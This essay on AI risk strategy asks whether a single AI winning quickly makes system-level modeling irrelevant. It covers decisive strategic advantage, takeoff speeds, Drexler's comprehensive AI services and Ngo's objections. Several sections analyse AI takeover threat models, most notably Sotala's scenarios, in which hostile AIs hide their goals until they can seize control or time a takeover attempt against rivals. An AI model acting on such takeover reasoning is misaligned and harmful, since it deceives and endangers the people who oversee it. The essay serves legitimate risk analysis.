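# Does the prospect of one AI winning quickly make system-level modeling of AI risk irrelevant?

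## What a decisive advantage is and what the argument claims

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked whether the first project to build an AI far more capable than people would gain such a lead. Researchers who study catastrophic AI risk still disagree. Some expect one AI, or the company or state that owns it, to gain this lead quickly and determine the future alone, while others expect many AI systems with many owners and none in control.

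The disagreement affects how researchers study AI risk as well as what they forecast. Scientists have tools for modeling how large numbers of actors behave together, which they use on markets, epidemics and power grids, and some researchers want to apply them to AI risk. Anyone who expects a single AI to win quickly may think this is wasted effort, because only one actor would matter and there would be no group to model. Whether that follows depends partly on a few terms that writers define differently.

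### Having an advantage and using it

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), as quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), as "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defines it more plainly as the capability to take over the world. The definition covers what the holder could do, but not whether the holder tries or by what means. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists mass persuasion, cyberattacks and economic strength as possible routes. It treats which of these would work, and whether other countries could retaliate, as open questions.

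People often compare a decisive advantage in AI to the years after 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on a widely read AI scenario, calls superintelligence a decisive advantage "in the same sense as nukes", and points out that the United States let its lead lapse instead of attacking. But it isn't clear that the lead was decisive. In the discussion under Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one commenter thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it alone had the bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Nobody knows who was right, because that war was never fought, and most claims that someone has a decisive advantage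 will also be about a contest that hasn't taken place.

Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough now. Some of today's rivals have nuclear weapons, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* tightens Bostrom's definition by requiring the holder to have effective countermeasures against every move its opponents could make. On that definition, judging whether somebody has a decisive strategic advantage requires working out what the opponents could do, which is a simple form of modeling several actors at once.

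A DSA is different from a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship could qualify, and so could a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop. The holder of a DSA could decline to create a singleton, and a singleton could arise without anyone ever having a DSA, for instance because all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept the same basic values. Bostrom adds that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and might contain many independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

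An outcome is unipolar when one actor dominates, and multipolar when there are several actors and none can dominate the rest. A multipolar world can later become unipolar. In the multipolar scenario of *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, AI progress stalls before anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), perhaps because of international treaties, but a later shift in the balance of power could still produce a singleton.

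### Two meanings of "slow"

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. People disagree about whether it will be fast or slow, and they often mean different things by "fast" and "slow".

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier post from the same reading group, he defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, mainly because he expects AI to take over the work of improving AI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead uses growth in world economic output. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes his definition of a slow takeoff, which requires "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.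 Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, while one that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. So Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history, and it could be over in less than a decade.

*a slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a small model. Suppose that AI can substitute perfectly for human labor, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that human output stays at 1 while AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output is also 1, because total output then goes from 2 to 4. AI output was 1/81 four years earlier, then 1/27, 1/9 and 1/3, so total output grew by about 2.5 percent in the first of those four years, 7 percent in the second, 20 percent in the third and 50 percent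 in the fourth. Total output nearly doubles over the four years, and it fully doubles if human output grows by even half a percent a year. The takeoff then counts as slow, although someone living through it would have seen little that was unusual until about two years before the economy began doubling annually. If AI output quadruples each year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only half of human output. That is too early for a four-year doubling to have finished, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test.

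Like Bostrom, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord define takeoff speed by duration, but they call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. "Slow takeoff" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer defines it. A three-year takeoff is moderate for Bostrom and slow for Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and it could be slow or fast for Christiano, depending on how world output changed along the way.

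None of these definitions settles how many winners there will be. *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* includes the suggestion to ask instead whether a takeoff will be concentrated in one project or country or distributed across many. Speed and concentration are related, but a slow takeoff could still be concentrated, as AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues.

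### What system-level models do

System-level modeling is the study of how AIs, people, firms and states behave as a group when many of them interact. Its tools include system dynamics, which tracks how quantities such as money or computing power build up and decline. Three other tools are easiest to explain with toy examples.

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which each actor follows its own simple rule and the modeler observes how the whole system behaves. Imagine five AI laboratories that test each new model for 12, 10, 10, 8 and 6 weeks before release. In every round, each of the four slower laboratories closes half the gap between its testing time and that of the fastest. The fastest cuts its own testing time by a week whenever a rival has come within a week of it. After six rounds, the fastest laboratory tests for three weeks, and the average has dropped from 9.2 weeks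 to 4.1 and continues to fall. Testing declines because the laboratories react to each other, even though none of them has a rule to give up testing.

In a network cascade, failure spreads along connections. Suppose ten companies form a ring, each relying on AI services from its two neighbors, and one of them fails. If one failed neighbor is enough to make a company fail, the whole ring is down after five steps, but if both neighbors must fail first, the damage stops at the first company. The two cases differ only in how much disruption each company can absorb.

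An evolutionary game models a population in which successful strategies get copied. Suppose AI agents meet in pairs to bargain over a contract worth 4. Two yielding agents split it and get 2 each. An aggressive agent takes all 4 from a yielding one, while two aggressive agents fight and lose 3 each on average. If users copy whichever kind of agent earns more, aggression spreads while it is rare, because most opponents yield. It stops spreading when 40 percent of agents are aggressive, because both kinds then earn 1.2 on average. Every agent would earn 2 if all of them yielded, but aggression can spread in a population of yielding agents.

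In each of these examples, the result depends on rules and connections, so knowing every participant's aims would not be enough to predict it. Someone who expects a single winner can accept this and still doubt that it is relevant to catastrophe.

### The irrelevance argument

The doubt can be written out in four steps:

1. Some actor will gain a DSA.
2. It will do so too quickly for the other actors to matter.
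3. Afterwards, the outcome depends only on the winner's goals.
4. So models of many interacting actors add little to the study of AI catastrophe.

This argument is a reconstruction, because people who hold the view mostly leave it unstated. It shows more in what they choose to work on than in what they publish. Close versions of the first three steps have been published. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) describes the case for domination by a single AI roughly as steps 1 and 2: in a fast takeoff, the forerunner becomes superintelligent before anyone can catch up, then disables the competing projects. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also says that the holder of a DSA could stop all other AI programs by threat or force. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, attributes to him a claim close to step 3, that a system with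 enough of an edge in intelligence will gain a DSA and "determine the fate of the world and universe". None of these passages is about research methods, so step 4 goes beyond them.

Step 1 does not imply step 2, because an actor could gain a DSA after a long struggle in which its rivals mattered a great deal. Step 3 has a gap too. If the outcome depends on the winner's goals, and the race affects who wins and how carefully they built their AI, then the outcome also depends on the race. To answer this, a defender of the argument has to say that the race is too short or too simple to need a model, or that every plausible winner would have much the same goals.

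Step 4 can be read as a strong or a weak conclusion. The strong conclusion is that system-level modeling is irrelevant, meaning that it has practically nothing to offer anyone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe. The weak one is only that it deserves lower priority than other work, such as research on how to give a powerful AI acceptable goals. People can easily confuse the two in conversation and treat evidence for the weak conclusion as evidence for the strong one.

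A simple piece of bookkeeping keeps them apart. It is only an accounting device and predicts nothing by itself:

value of modeling = (1 − p) × M + p × (B + A)

Here p is the probability that some actor gains a DSA, and M is the value of system-level modeling if nobody does. B is the value of that modeling for the period before a DSA, and A is its value for the period after. The strong conclusion holds only if p is close to 1 and both B and A are close to 0.

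B covers the race and any damage the contestants do during it. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power could bring serious costs and risks. A is harder to judge. If a singleton can contain as many actors as a liberal democracy, there will still be interactions to study after somebody wins. But a defender of the argument can reasonably reply that a singleton can, by definition, suppress any threat to itself, so whatever happens inside it happens only because the singleton allows it. A would then be worth much only if the danger lay in something the singleton allowed or failed to foresee.

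Suppose, for illustration, that M is 10 and p is 0.9. If B and A are both 0, the value of modeling is 1, a tenth of what it would be if a DSA were impossible. If B is 4 and A is 1, the value is 5.5. Someone with another project worth 6 should still choose that project, so the weak conclusion holds, but modeling is far from irrelevant. When p is high, the value of modeling depends mostly on B and A, so arguments about how likely a DSA is do little to settle whether modeling is irrelevant. If modeling helped most in the run-up to a DSA, so that B and A together exceeded M, a higher p would make modeling more valuable.

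The device also treats p as fixed, although good modeling might help governments change it. It doesn't specify a time period either, and p over the next ten years can be much lower than p over the next thousand. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, but he gives no deadline, and his singletons include world republics that nobody imposed by force. His opinion is therefore not an estimate of p for a quick DSA and doesn't support step 2.

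## The theoretical case that one winner makes interactions unimportant

Step 2 is the claim that the winner will advance too quickly for the other actors to matter. Its main support comes from two chapters of *Superintelligence*. In one, Bostrom works out how quickly a machine could go from human-level ability to far beyond it. In the other, he compares that time with the usual time lag between competing projects.

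### How a short lead could be enough

*Superintelligence 6* gives Bostrom's model of improvement as a single equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from people. Bostrom expects this effort to increase when a machine reaches human level, because success will attract interest and investment. Later, at a point he calls crossover, the machine starts to supply most of the effort to improve itself. From then on, every gain in intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

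Recalcitrance might stay low at the same time, because a project can buy more hardware, a machine that has learned to read can work through the whole internet, and one missing insight may turn up after everything else is in place. A commenter in the reading group objected that any project would probably have used such resources already on its way to human level. Developers of today's language models, for example, trained them on the internet from the start.

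Katja Grace, who wrote the post, laid out Bostrom's argument in ten steps and didn't think it held. She found the step about the period before crossover most controversial. It requires either that growth already be explosive or that crossover be close, and she doubted both. She gave the example of Google making its search engine 10 percent faster. If its employees spent 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement would come only 1.0005 times as fast. Her example dates from 2014, and a company whose AI does much of its programming is closer to crossover than a company that makes a search engine. But the same calculation applies, because the gain depends on how much of the company's whole effort the AI speeds up.

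Bostrom's second chapter is about the gap between projects. According to Grace's summary, he thinks leading projects have usually been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If takeoff is shorter than the gap, the leader finishes takeoff before the follower starts. For example, if takeoff lasted one week and the gap were six months, the follower would still be more than five months from starting its own takeoff when the leader became superintelligent.

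Bostrom adds that the leader may win even if the two takeoffs overlap, and his equation shows when. Suppose the follower is always one month behind and effort grows in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. At a growth rate of one twelfth per month, the leader stays about 9 percent more capable than the follower, however long the race lasts.

Now suppose that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. Intelligence then grows in proportion to its own square, and if human level is 1, the leader's intelligence after t months is 12/(12 − t). The leader is 8 percent ahead at the start and 17 percent ahead after six months. Three days before the end of the twelfth month, it is 11 times as capable as the follower, which is still only one month behind. (The formula reaches infinity at twelve months, so some physical limit would have to stop the process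 earlier.)

Whether a one-month lead is decisive therefore depends heavily on how recalcitrance changes, and nobody knows how it will change. Bostrom doesn't define intelligence in a way that anyone could measure. Muehlhauser (2012), who defends the plausibility of an intelligence explosion, leaves a better definition to future work, but suggests measuring how well a system achieves results over a standard range of environments, with a penalty for the resources it uses.

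Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissent to Grace's post, compares the leader with the whole world instead of with the next project. He argues that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else unless its advantage makes up for its small size. He estimates that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same reasoning, a team with $100 billion would need to become only 100 times as productive, so the growth of AI budgets has weakened this objection since 2014. One commenter replied that a project need only overcome the world's armies, and could steal what it didn't produce. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize a dominant firm's assets by force.

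### Why the explosion might stay inside one project

The idea of an intelligence explosion is much older than Bostrom's book. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that a machine smarter than people would also be better at designing machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, later argued that the resulting takeoff could last days or even hours. He also expected it to be local, meaning it would happen inside one project while the rest of the world went on much as before.

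Yudkowsky's central reason is that an AI that improves its own design can immediately use the improved design to look for the next improvement. A company that invents a better tool usually sells it, which helps its rivals, but an AI can benefit from its own progress without selling anything. He also thinks that people overestimate the range of human intelligence, and that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, an AI could seem unimpressive for years and then pass the whole human range before its competitors had time to react.

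Hardware could make the jump larger. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* describes a "hardware overhang", in which computers become powerful enough for human-level AI before anyone knows how to program it. Whoever found the right algorithm could then run thousands or millions of AIs at once on cheap existing machines.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length on this subject, thought much of their disagreement was about architecture, the overall design of an AI system. If one new architecture can make a huge difference, the project that finds it can get far ahead of the others. Hanson had worked on AI for nine years and, as Grace quotes him, never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. In his experience, most big systems improved when their builders got many details right. Many small improvements are harder for one project to find alone,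 and harder to keep secret, than a single new architecture.

The kind of AI that companies have since built counts against the fastest version of Yudkowsky's story. Pimpale notes that Yudkowsky was at first skeptical of deep learning and thought people were more likely to build AI by programming it explicitly. Such an AI could have rewritten itself without long training. Large language models need long training, so Pimpale expects them to take months to years to become strongly superintelligent, with several projects perhaps taking off at the same time. This makes a DSA less likely, but by Bostrom's comparison, a project that is a year ahead could still gain one if takeoff lasts six months.

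### Whether the winner's goals are all that matters

Suppose one project wins quickly. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with a DSA would be more likely than a group of people with one to use it to form a singleton. Yudkowsky coined the term "pivotal act" for using a well-behaved AI to stop all competing projects. In either case the losers have no further influence, which is the basis for the claim in step 3 that the outcome now depends only on the winner's goals.

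In the language of probability, step 3 is a claim of conditional independence. Two things are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, either of them tells you nothing more about the other. For example, once you know which blood-group genes a child has, knowing the parents' genes doesn't help you to predict the child's blood group. If Y is the outcome, G the winner's goals and E the earlier population of competing projects, step 3 says:

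P(Y | G, E) = P(Y | G)

Even if this is true, it doesn't make E unimportant. The child got those genes from the parents, and the winner got its goals from a project that was competing with others. Nobody knows G in advance, so the probability of a good outcome, as seen from before the race ends, is an average over the goals that the winner might have:

P(Y | E) = Σ P(Y | G) × P(G | E)

Suppose the outcome is good 90 percent of the time if the winner has acceptable goals and never good otherwise. The winner has a 60 percent chance of having acceptable goals after a calm race, but only a 20 percent chance after a hurried one. The probability of a good outcome is then 54 percent after the calm race and 18 percent after the hurried one. Step 3 holds exactly in this example, yet a good outcome is three times as likely after the calm race.

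Sotala (2016), in *AI risk model*, gives reasons to expect a real effect of this kind. If whoever deploys the most effective AI first can dominate the others, then projects that stop for extra safety work, or accept safeguards that reduce performance, may never get to deploy theirs. Even if nobody is careless, having more projects makes it more likely that at least one fails to contain its AI. Sotala notes that a very short takeoff doesn't remove the pressure to skip safeguards, because if competition is fierce, other teams may also be near the critical threshold, so the first team still has no time for them. The population also affects whether there is a single winner, since he expects more AIs if developers share their algorithms and hardware is cheap, and fewer if regulation limits who can build them.

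Step 3 also isn't exactly true. A war between the contestants could kill millions before anyone won, and even a winner with excellent goals couldn't undo those deaths. "The winner" also may not be a single actor with settled goals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns of "snap coups" in a winning country, in which whoever controls the AI overturns the government. An engineer might do this through a hidden backdoor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control a superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI. In these cases the outcome depends on a struggle within the winning side, possibly after the race between projects is over.

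### If every builder would lose control

A defender of the irrelevance argument can accept all of this and answer that the race makes no difference because every possible winner would have fatal goals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give the strongest grounds for this answer in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) says their main claim is that people will, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they build. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* puts the claim more starkly: life on Earth will end if OpenAI or another major AI company succeeds in its current plans.

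In the example above, this would reduce both the 60 percent and the 20 percent to nearly zero. The outcome would then be equally bad whether the race was calm or hurried, and whether America or China won. Models of who wins, or of how much safety work each contestant does, would add almost nothing. The book's argument doesn't depend on there being a single winner, because several uncontrolled superintelligences would be no safer for people than one.

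But if everyone dies when anyone builds superintelligence, the important question is whether anyone builds it, and that depends on many actors. Yudkowsky and Soares recognize this. On the book's website, MIRI offers a draft treaty, which would work only if enough countries sign it, keep to it and can check that others do. The plan also needs public support. According to a review in Astral Codex Ten, MIRI thinks the public may be ready to rise up against AI if somebody makes the case without hedging.

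Suppose that 20 companies and governments could build a superintelligence, and that each has a 1 percent chance per year of doing so despite a ban. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them succeeds within ten years is 87 percent. But they wouldn't be independent, because a country that suspects another of cheating might start cheating too, and reliable inspections could reduce the temptation for everyone at once. To estimate whether a ban would last, one has to model how its members respond to each other.

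Inspection is also difficult. Bostrom thinks large projects are easy to monitor, but small ones designed to be secret from the start are hard to trace. A commenter under Grace's post added that a country that wants to defect from a shared nuclear program needs its own reactors, while a defector from a shared AI program may need only some stolen thumb drives. That is less of a worry as long as the most capable AI needs huge data centers.

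Countries might also use force. *Superintelligence Strategy*, as Pimpale summarizes it, accepts that a DSA is possible in theory, but argues that other countries would have a strong incentive to attack the leading project before it got one. Whether they would attack depends on how far behind they expect to be. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that China is unlikely to be disempowered if its AI stays nearly as good as America's, even if the United States develops superintelligence a week earlier.

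The rejoinder also requires near-certainty. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven and lists what happens before the first superhuman AI among its open questions. Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary widely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites figures of over 95 percent for Yudkowsky, 50 percent for Christiano and for AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and 10 to 25 percent for Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic.

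A 50 percent chance that the winner loses control of its AI can mean two things. It may mean that about half of all possible builders would lose control, in which case it matters a great deal who wins and how careful they are. Or it may mean that either all of them would lose control or none would, with equal probability. Differences in care would then matter little, but if none would lose control, the winner would be a company or state with a controllable superintelligence, and it would matter very much which one.

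### Rivals that can't afford to wait

Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* considers when AIs would choose to act, which the arguments so far leave out. Writers on AI risk usually assume that an AI with hostile goals will cooperate with people until it can achieve a DSA, because an earlier attempt might fail. Sotala points out that this assumes there is only one such AI. If two AIs could each achieve a DSA by preparing for long enough, then the longer either of them prepares, the more likely the other is to act first.

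This effect can be strong. Suppose that an AI's attempt to take over would have a 10 percent chance of succeeding today, and that each month of preparation adds 10 percentage points, up to 90 percent after eight months. An AI without rivals should wait the full eight months. Now add a rival that has a 30 percent chance each month of moving first and winning. An AI that still plans to wait eight months has only a 5 percent chance of taking over, because the rival will almost certainly have moved by then. It does best to plan to act after two months, when an attempt would have a 30 percent chance of succeeding. If the rival's chance of moving is 60 percent a month, the AI does best to act immediately, with a 10 percent chance of succeeding.

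The rival can do the same calculation, so each has reason to expect the other to move early, and so to move even earlier itself. The example assumes that the AI cares only about winning and considers being shut down by people no worse than losing to its rival. An AI with something to lose would be more patient. The United States held back while it had the lead in atomic weapons. Pimpale recounts that several hawks wanted a preventive war, but Eisenhower balked at the number of deaths.

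Whether an AI turns on people, and how capable it is when it does, can therefore depend on how many rivals it has. An AI that acts early is more likely to fail, which is better for people, but a failed attempt can still do enormous harm. In Sotala's terms, an AI has a "major strategic advantage" if it has enough technology and other strengths to cause a global catastrophe, which he defines as serious harm to people's well-being around the world and at least ten million deaths. An AI could have this advantage without being superintelligent if it were good enough at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. Sotala notes that anyone authorized to use a country's nuclear arsenal could start a third world war with only human intelligence.

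A catastrophe therefore doesn't require a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that killed most of humanity and destroyed itself in the process would never have had one. One of Sotala's scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", involves many AIs of modest ability. Each expects to fail if it rebels, but expects a more capable AI to appear if it waits, so they rebel one after another and do catastrophic damage before people contain them all.

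One objection is that the irrelevance argument is about catastrophes from which humanity can't recover, and ten million deaths would not be one. Sotala answers that the smaller kind can lead to the larger, because damaged institutions find it harder to coordinate and plan, so the next AI that escapes control may do more harm. A better objection is that the pressure to act early disappears if the leader is far enough ahead, as step 2 assumes. But the leader would also have to know that it was far ahead. If secret projects are as hard to trace as Bostrom thinks, an AI with no close rival might still act early because it can't rule one out.

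### Who expects a single winner

In 2014, Grace wrote that few people believed a single AI project would get to dictate the future. The belief has since become much more prominent. Pimpale describes it as a background assumption in a lot of work on AI policy. He attributes much of its prominence to *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicts a race between the United States and China.

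*The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a paper for a 2026 conference on AI safety and ethics, sorts experts' published views into three groups. Those who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor to build superintelligence to keep control of it and gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) over everyone else. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect progress at a similar speed, but think people will lose control. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over many jobs without allowing anyone to dominate the world. The paper says that Aschenbrenner, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Yann LeCun each fit fairly neatly into one group, but other experts don't. It cites Amodei when discussing all three doctrines, and notes that many experts who mainly hold the dominance doctrine also see a significant chance of catastrophe. It doesn't count how many people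 hold each view.

Some AI companies seem to be planning for a single winner. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren (2026) describes a plan to slow the race where possible and improve the odds that a singleton has acceptable goals. He says this is largely the stated strategy of leading Western laboratories. He contrasts it with a future in which many AIs compete and cooperate in a fairly stable balance.

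People who expect a single winner don't necessarily conclude that interactions are unimportant. Those who hold the dominance doctrine often focus on the race because they regard China as a serious contender and want an alliance of democracies to stay ahead and press other countries to accept limits on the technology. Some who hold the extinction doctrine worry that the race will make developers cut corners on safety.

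## Replies from theory: general capability spread over many AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that AI could become better than people at every task without any one system being good at all of them. He doubts that advanced AI will be a single system that can do everything and keeps making itself smarter, which is what people who expect a single winner often picture. If he is right, even a project that wins the race will contain a large population of AIs, and what the project does may depend on how they interact.

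### How services could add up to general intelligence

Drexler calls his model comprehensive AI services (CAIS). A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Translating a document and planning a car's route are both services. Large services use smaller ones, as a self-driving car uses separate components to see, plan and steer. The definition leaves open how the system works inside.

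*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler's slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, gives a short version of the argument. AI will be able to automate human tasks, and AI research and development is itself "a bunch of tasks to automate". AI will therefore automate that too, and each improvement will speed up work on the next. One program might search for better network designs while another designs chips and a third writes tests. AI technology as a whole then improves itself without any single system doing so.

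This could happen quickly. Suppose that developing a new model takes ten equally long tasks, one after another, and that automating a task makes it ten times as fast. Development is then 1.8 times as fast with five tasks automated, 5.3 times with nine, and 10 times with all ten. Automating the last task adds almost half of the final speed, because until then the work people still do by hand takes up most of the time. A takeoff driven by services could therefore be gradual for years and then abrupt. Drexler does not predict a slow takeoff, and he thinks an intelligence explosion may come more directly through services than through a self-improving agent.

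The argument also depends on Drexler's definition of general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. People learn and perform tasks with the same brain, but they can perform without learning. If a drug stopped an expert from forming long-term memories, we would still consider the expert intelligent. AI developers routinely separate learning from performing by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that learns nothing more. Learning to do something new can then be a service like any other. When a customer asks for something that no existing system can do, a set of development services designs, trains and tests a system that can. Together, all the services have the breadth that writers on AI usually attribute to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to do any task that people routinely do.

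Drexler thinks the practical reasons for building a single self-improving agent are weak, because of the order in which abilities would appear. An AI that can improve itself must first be good at developing AI. Its owners could use that skill to speed up their ordinary research and make whatever products their customers want, before the system had enough knowledge of the world to take it over. Building the same skill into one opaque agent would add work and danger without adding any service that customers couldn't get otherwise. Developers would also lose some advantages of ordinary engineering, such as testing components separately and using one system to critique another's output.

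He expects somebody to build such an agent unless others prevent it, since many people want to and advanced services would make it easier. But the agent would arrive in a world that already had superhuman services, some of which could help contain it.

### The steps this denies

Drexler's model weakens step 3 of the irrelevance argument more than the other steps. Step 3 claims that after somebody wins, the outcome depends only on the winner's goals. This is most plausible if the winner is one AI with one set of goals. Drexler points out that a system of AI services need not have a single set of goals, even if every component has consistent preferences.

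An old voting paradox shows that a system's choices can depend on more than the goals of its component services. Suppose that three planning services rank three plans. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the system compares A and B first and then sets the winner against C, it chooses C. If it starts with B and C, it chooses A. Someone who knew the goals of all three services still couldn't predict the plan without knowing the order of the votes.

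The model also weakens step 2, the claim that the winner will move too quickly for others to matter, though Drexler does not rebut step 1. Yudkowsky expected the intelligence explosion to stay inside one project. Drexler expects the tools of AI development to be spread over many organizations, so that any one system, however capable, would have far less capability than the rest of the world's AI combined. This forecast about who will own the tools doesn't follow from the claim that AI will consist of services.

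### Whether integrated agents would outperform services

Many people doubt that a collection of limited tools could compete with an AI that acts for itself. A tool AI only computes and advises, while an agent AI takes actions and learns from the results. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that tools will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents, because every problem is ultimately one of learning from the results of actions. If so, a company that sold only tools would lose customers to one that sold agents.

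This objection only partly applies to CAIS because its services can include agents. A program that drives a car without asking permission before each move is an agent with a limited task. Drexler also expects people to hand some decisions to AI sooner than others. Speed matters in a dogfight or a financial market, so he expects people to let AI choose the next move. They have more time to examine an AI's advice about strategy, so he thinks leaders will make those decisions themselves.

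Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the model with Drexler over several months, raised more specific objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He describes a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually, but weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Combining services is difficult because some tasks don't divide well. Ngo gives the example of writing his comments on Drexler's ideas. He had to keep an overall impression of the ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he doesn't see how one service could have done the understanding and another the writing. Suppose each handover between services has a 5 percent chance of losing something essential. A job that passes through ten services has nine handovers, so it gets through with nothing essential lost only 63 percent of the time. With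 two services the figure is 95 percent, but each service then does half of the job and is much closer to being a general agent. Ngo adds that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If services also need the same faculties, it may be more efficient to merge them into one system that can learn new tasks quickly.

Drexler's reply in his report is based on the division of labor. People learn organic chemistry, finance and customer relations separately because the subjects have little in common, and organizations of specialists do things that no individual can. Even a system trained on one task can develop specialized parts. In a translation system from 2017, a managing component sent each piece of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. These networks came to specialize in different aspects of language, although nobody had assigned them roles.

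This example also supports Ngo's argument. The small networks were parts of one trained system, and he accepts that a general AI may have parts. He doubts that developers who insist on specifying or understanding what each part does can keep up with developers who let training determine this. A system whose parts nobody understands lacks the separate testing and mutual criticism that make services attractive to Drexler.

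Ngo also worries that services will merge under pressure to be efficient. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the company may drop the executive and let the AI run everything, perhaps with the goal of maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. The danger comes from competition, because a company that would rather keep its executive may lose to one that lets an AI take over.

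Part of the disagreement is about which period matters most. Rohin Shah's 2019 summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, presents CAIS as a way AI could surpass people before a single general agent appears. Ngo, who agrees with most of what Shah wrote about the report, finds it plausible that services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But he expects unified agents to overtake services eventually, and he is most worried about the period when they do.

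Ngo therefore thinks technical researchers should concentrate on agents, though he is less confident of this than of his other claims. Reducing a 50 percent risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, more than the 4.5 removed by reducing a 5 percent risk by nine tenths. This supports giving lower priority to modeling many interacting AIs, but it doesn't make such modeling irrelevant, and Ngo himself values CAIS as a research agenda. The argument also depends on services being a much smaller risk than agents, which is less clear if a dangerous agent is most likely to arise from services merging into one.

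### What companies had built by 2026

Drexler was wrong about the components. In 2019 he thought it would be surprising if one network design proved best for playing Go, recognizing faces and translating French, and he found it hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalize over all human knowledge. A single trained large language model can now translate, write programs, summarize documents and answer medical questions. Four years after his report, Drexler accepted that this significantly weakened his claim that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, though he didn't think it settled the matter.

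He was closer to the truth about how companies would use AI. They train a general model, release a fixed version and run many instances of it at once, each with its own instructions, tools and task. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post from Anthropic, reports about 30,000 agents running at a time on one internal platform. So even a single developer now has a large population of AIs at work, and predicting what its AI will do requires considering how the instances divide up work, check each other and pass on mistakes.

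The number of agents doesn't confirm the rest of Drexler's picture, because it doesn't show how limited their tasks are, how closely people supervise them, or whether they differ enough to provide independent checks. Suppose that each of the 30,000 agents has a 1 percent chance of misbehaving. If the chances are independent, about 300 agents will misbehave, and the other 29,700 may catch them. If the fault lies in a model that all the agents share, there is a 99 percent chance that none misbehaves and a 1 percent chance that all do. The average number of misbehaving agents is 300 in both cases, but only the second could end with all of a company's AI acting against it.

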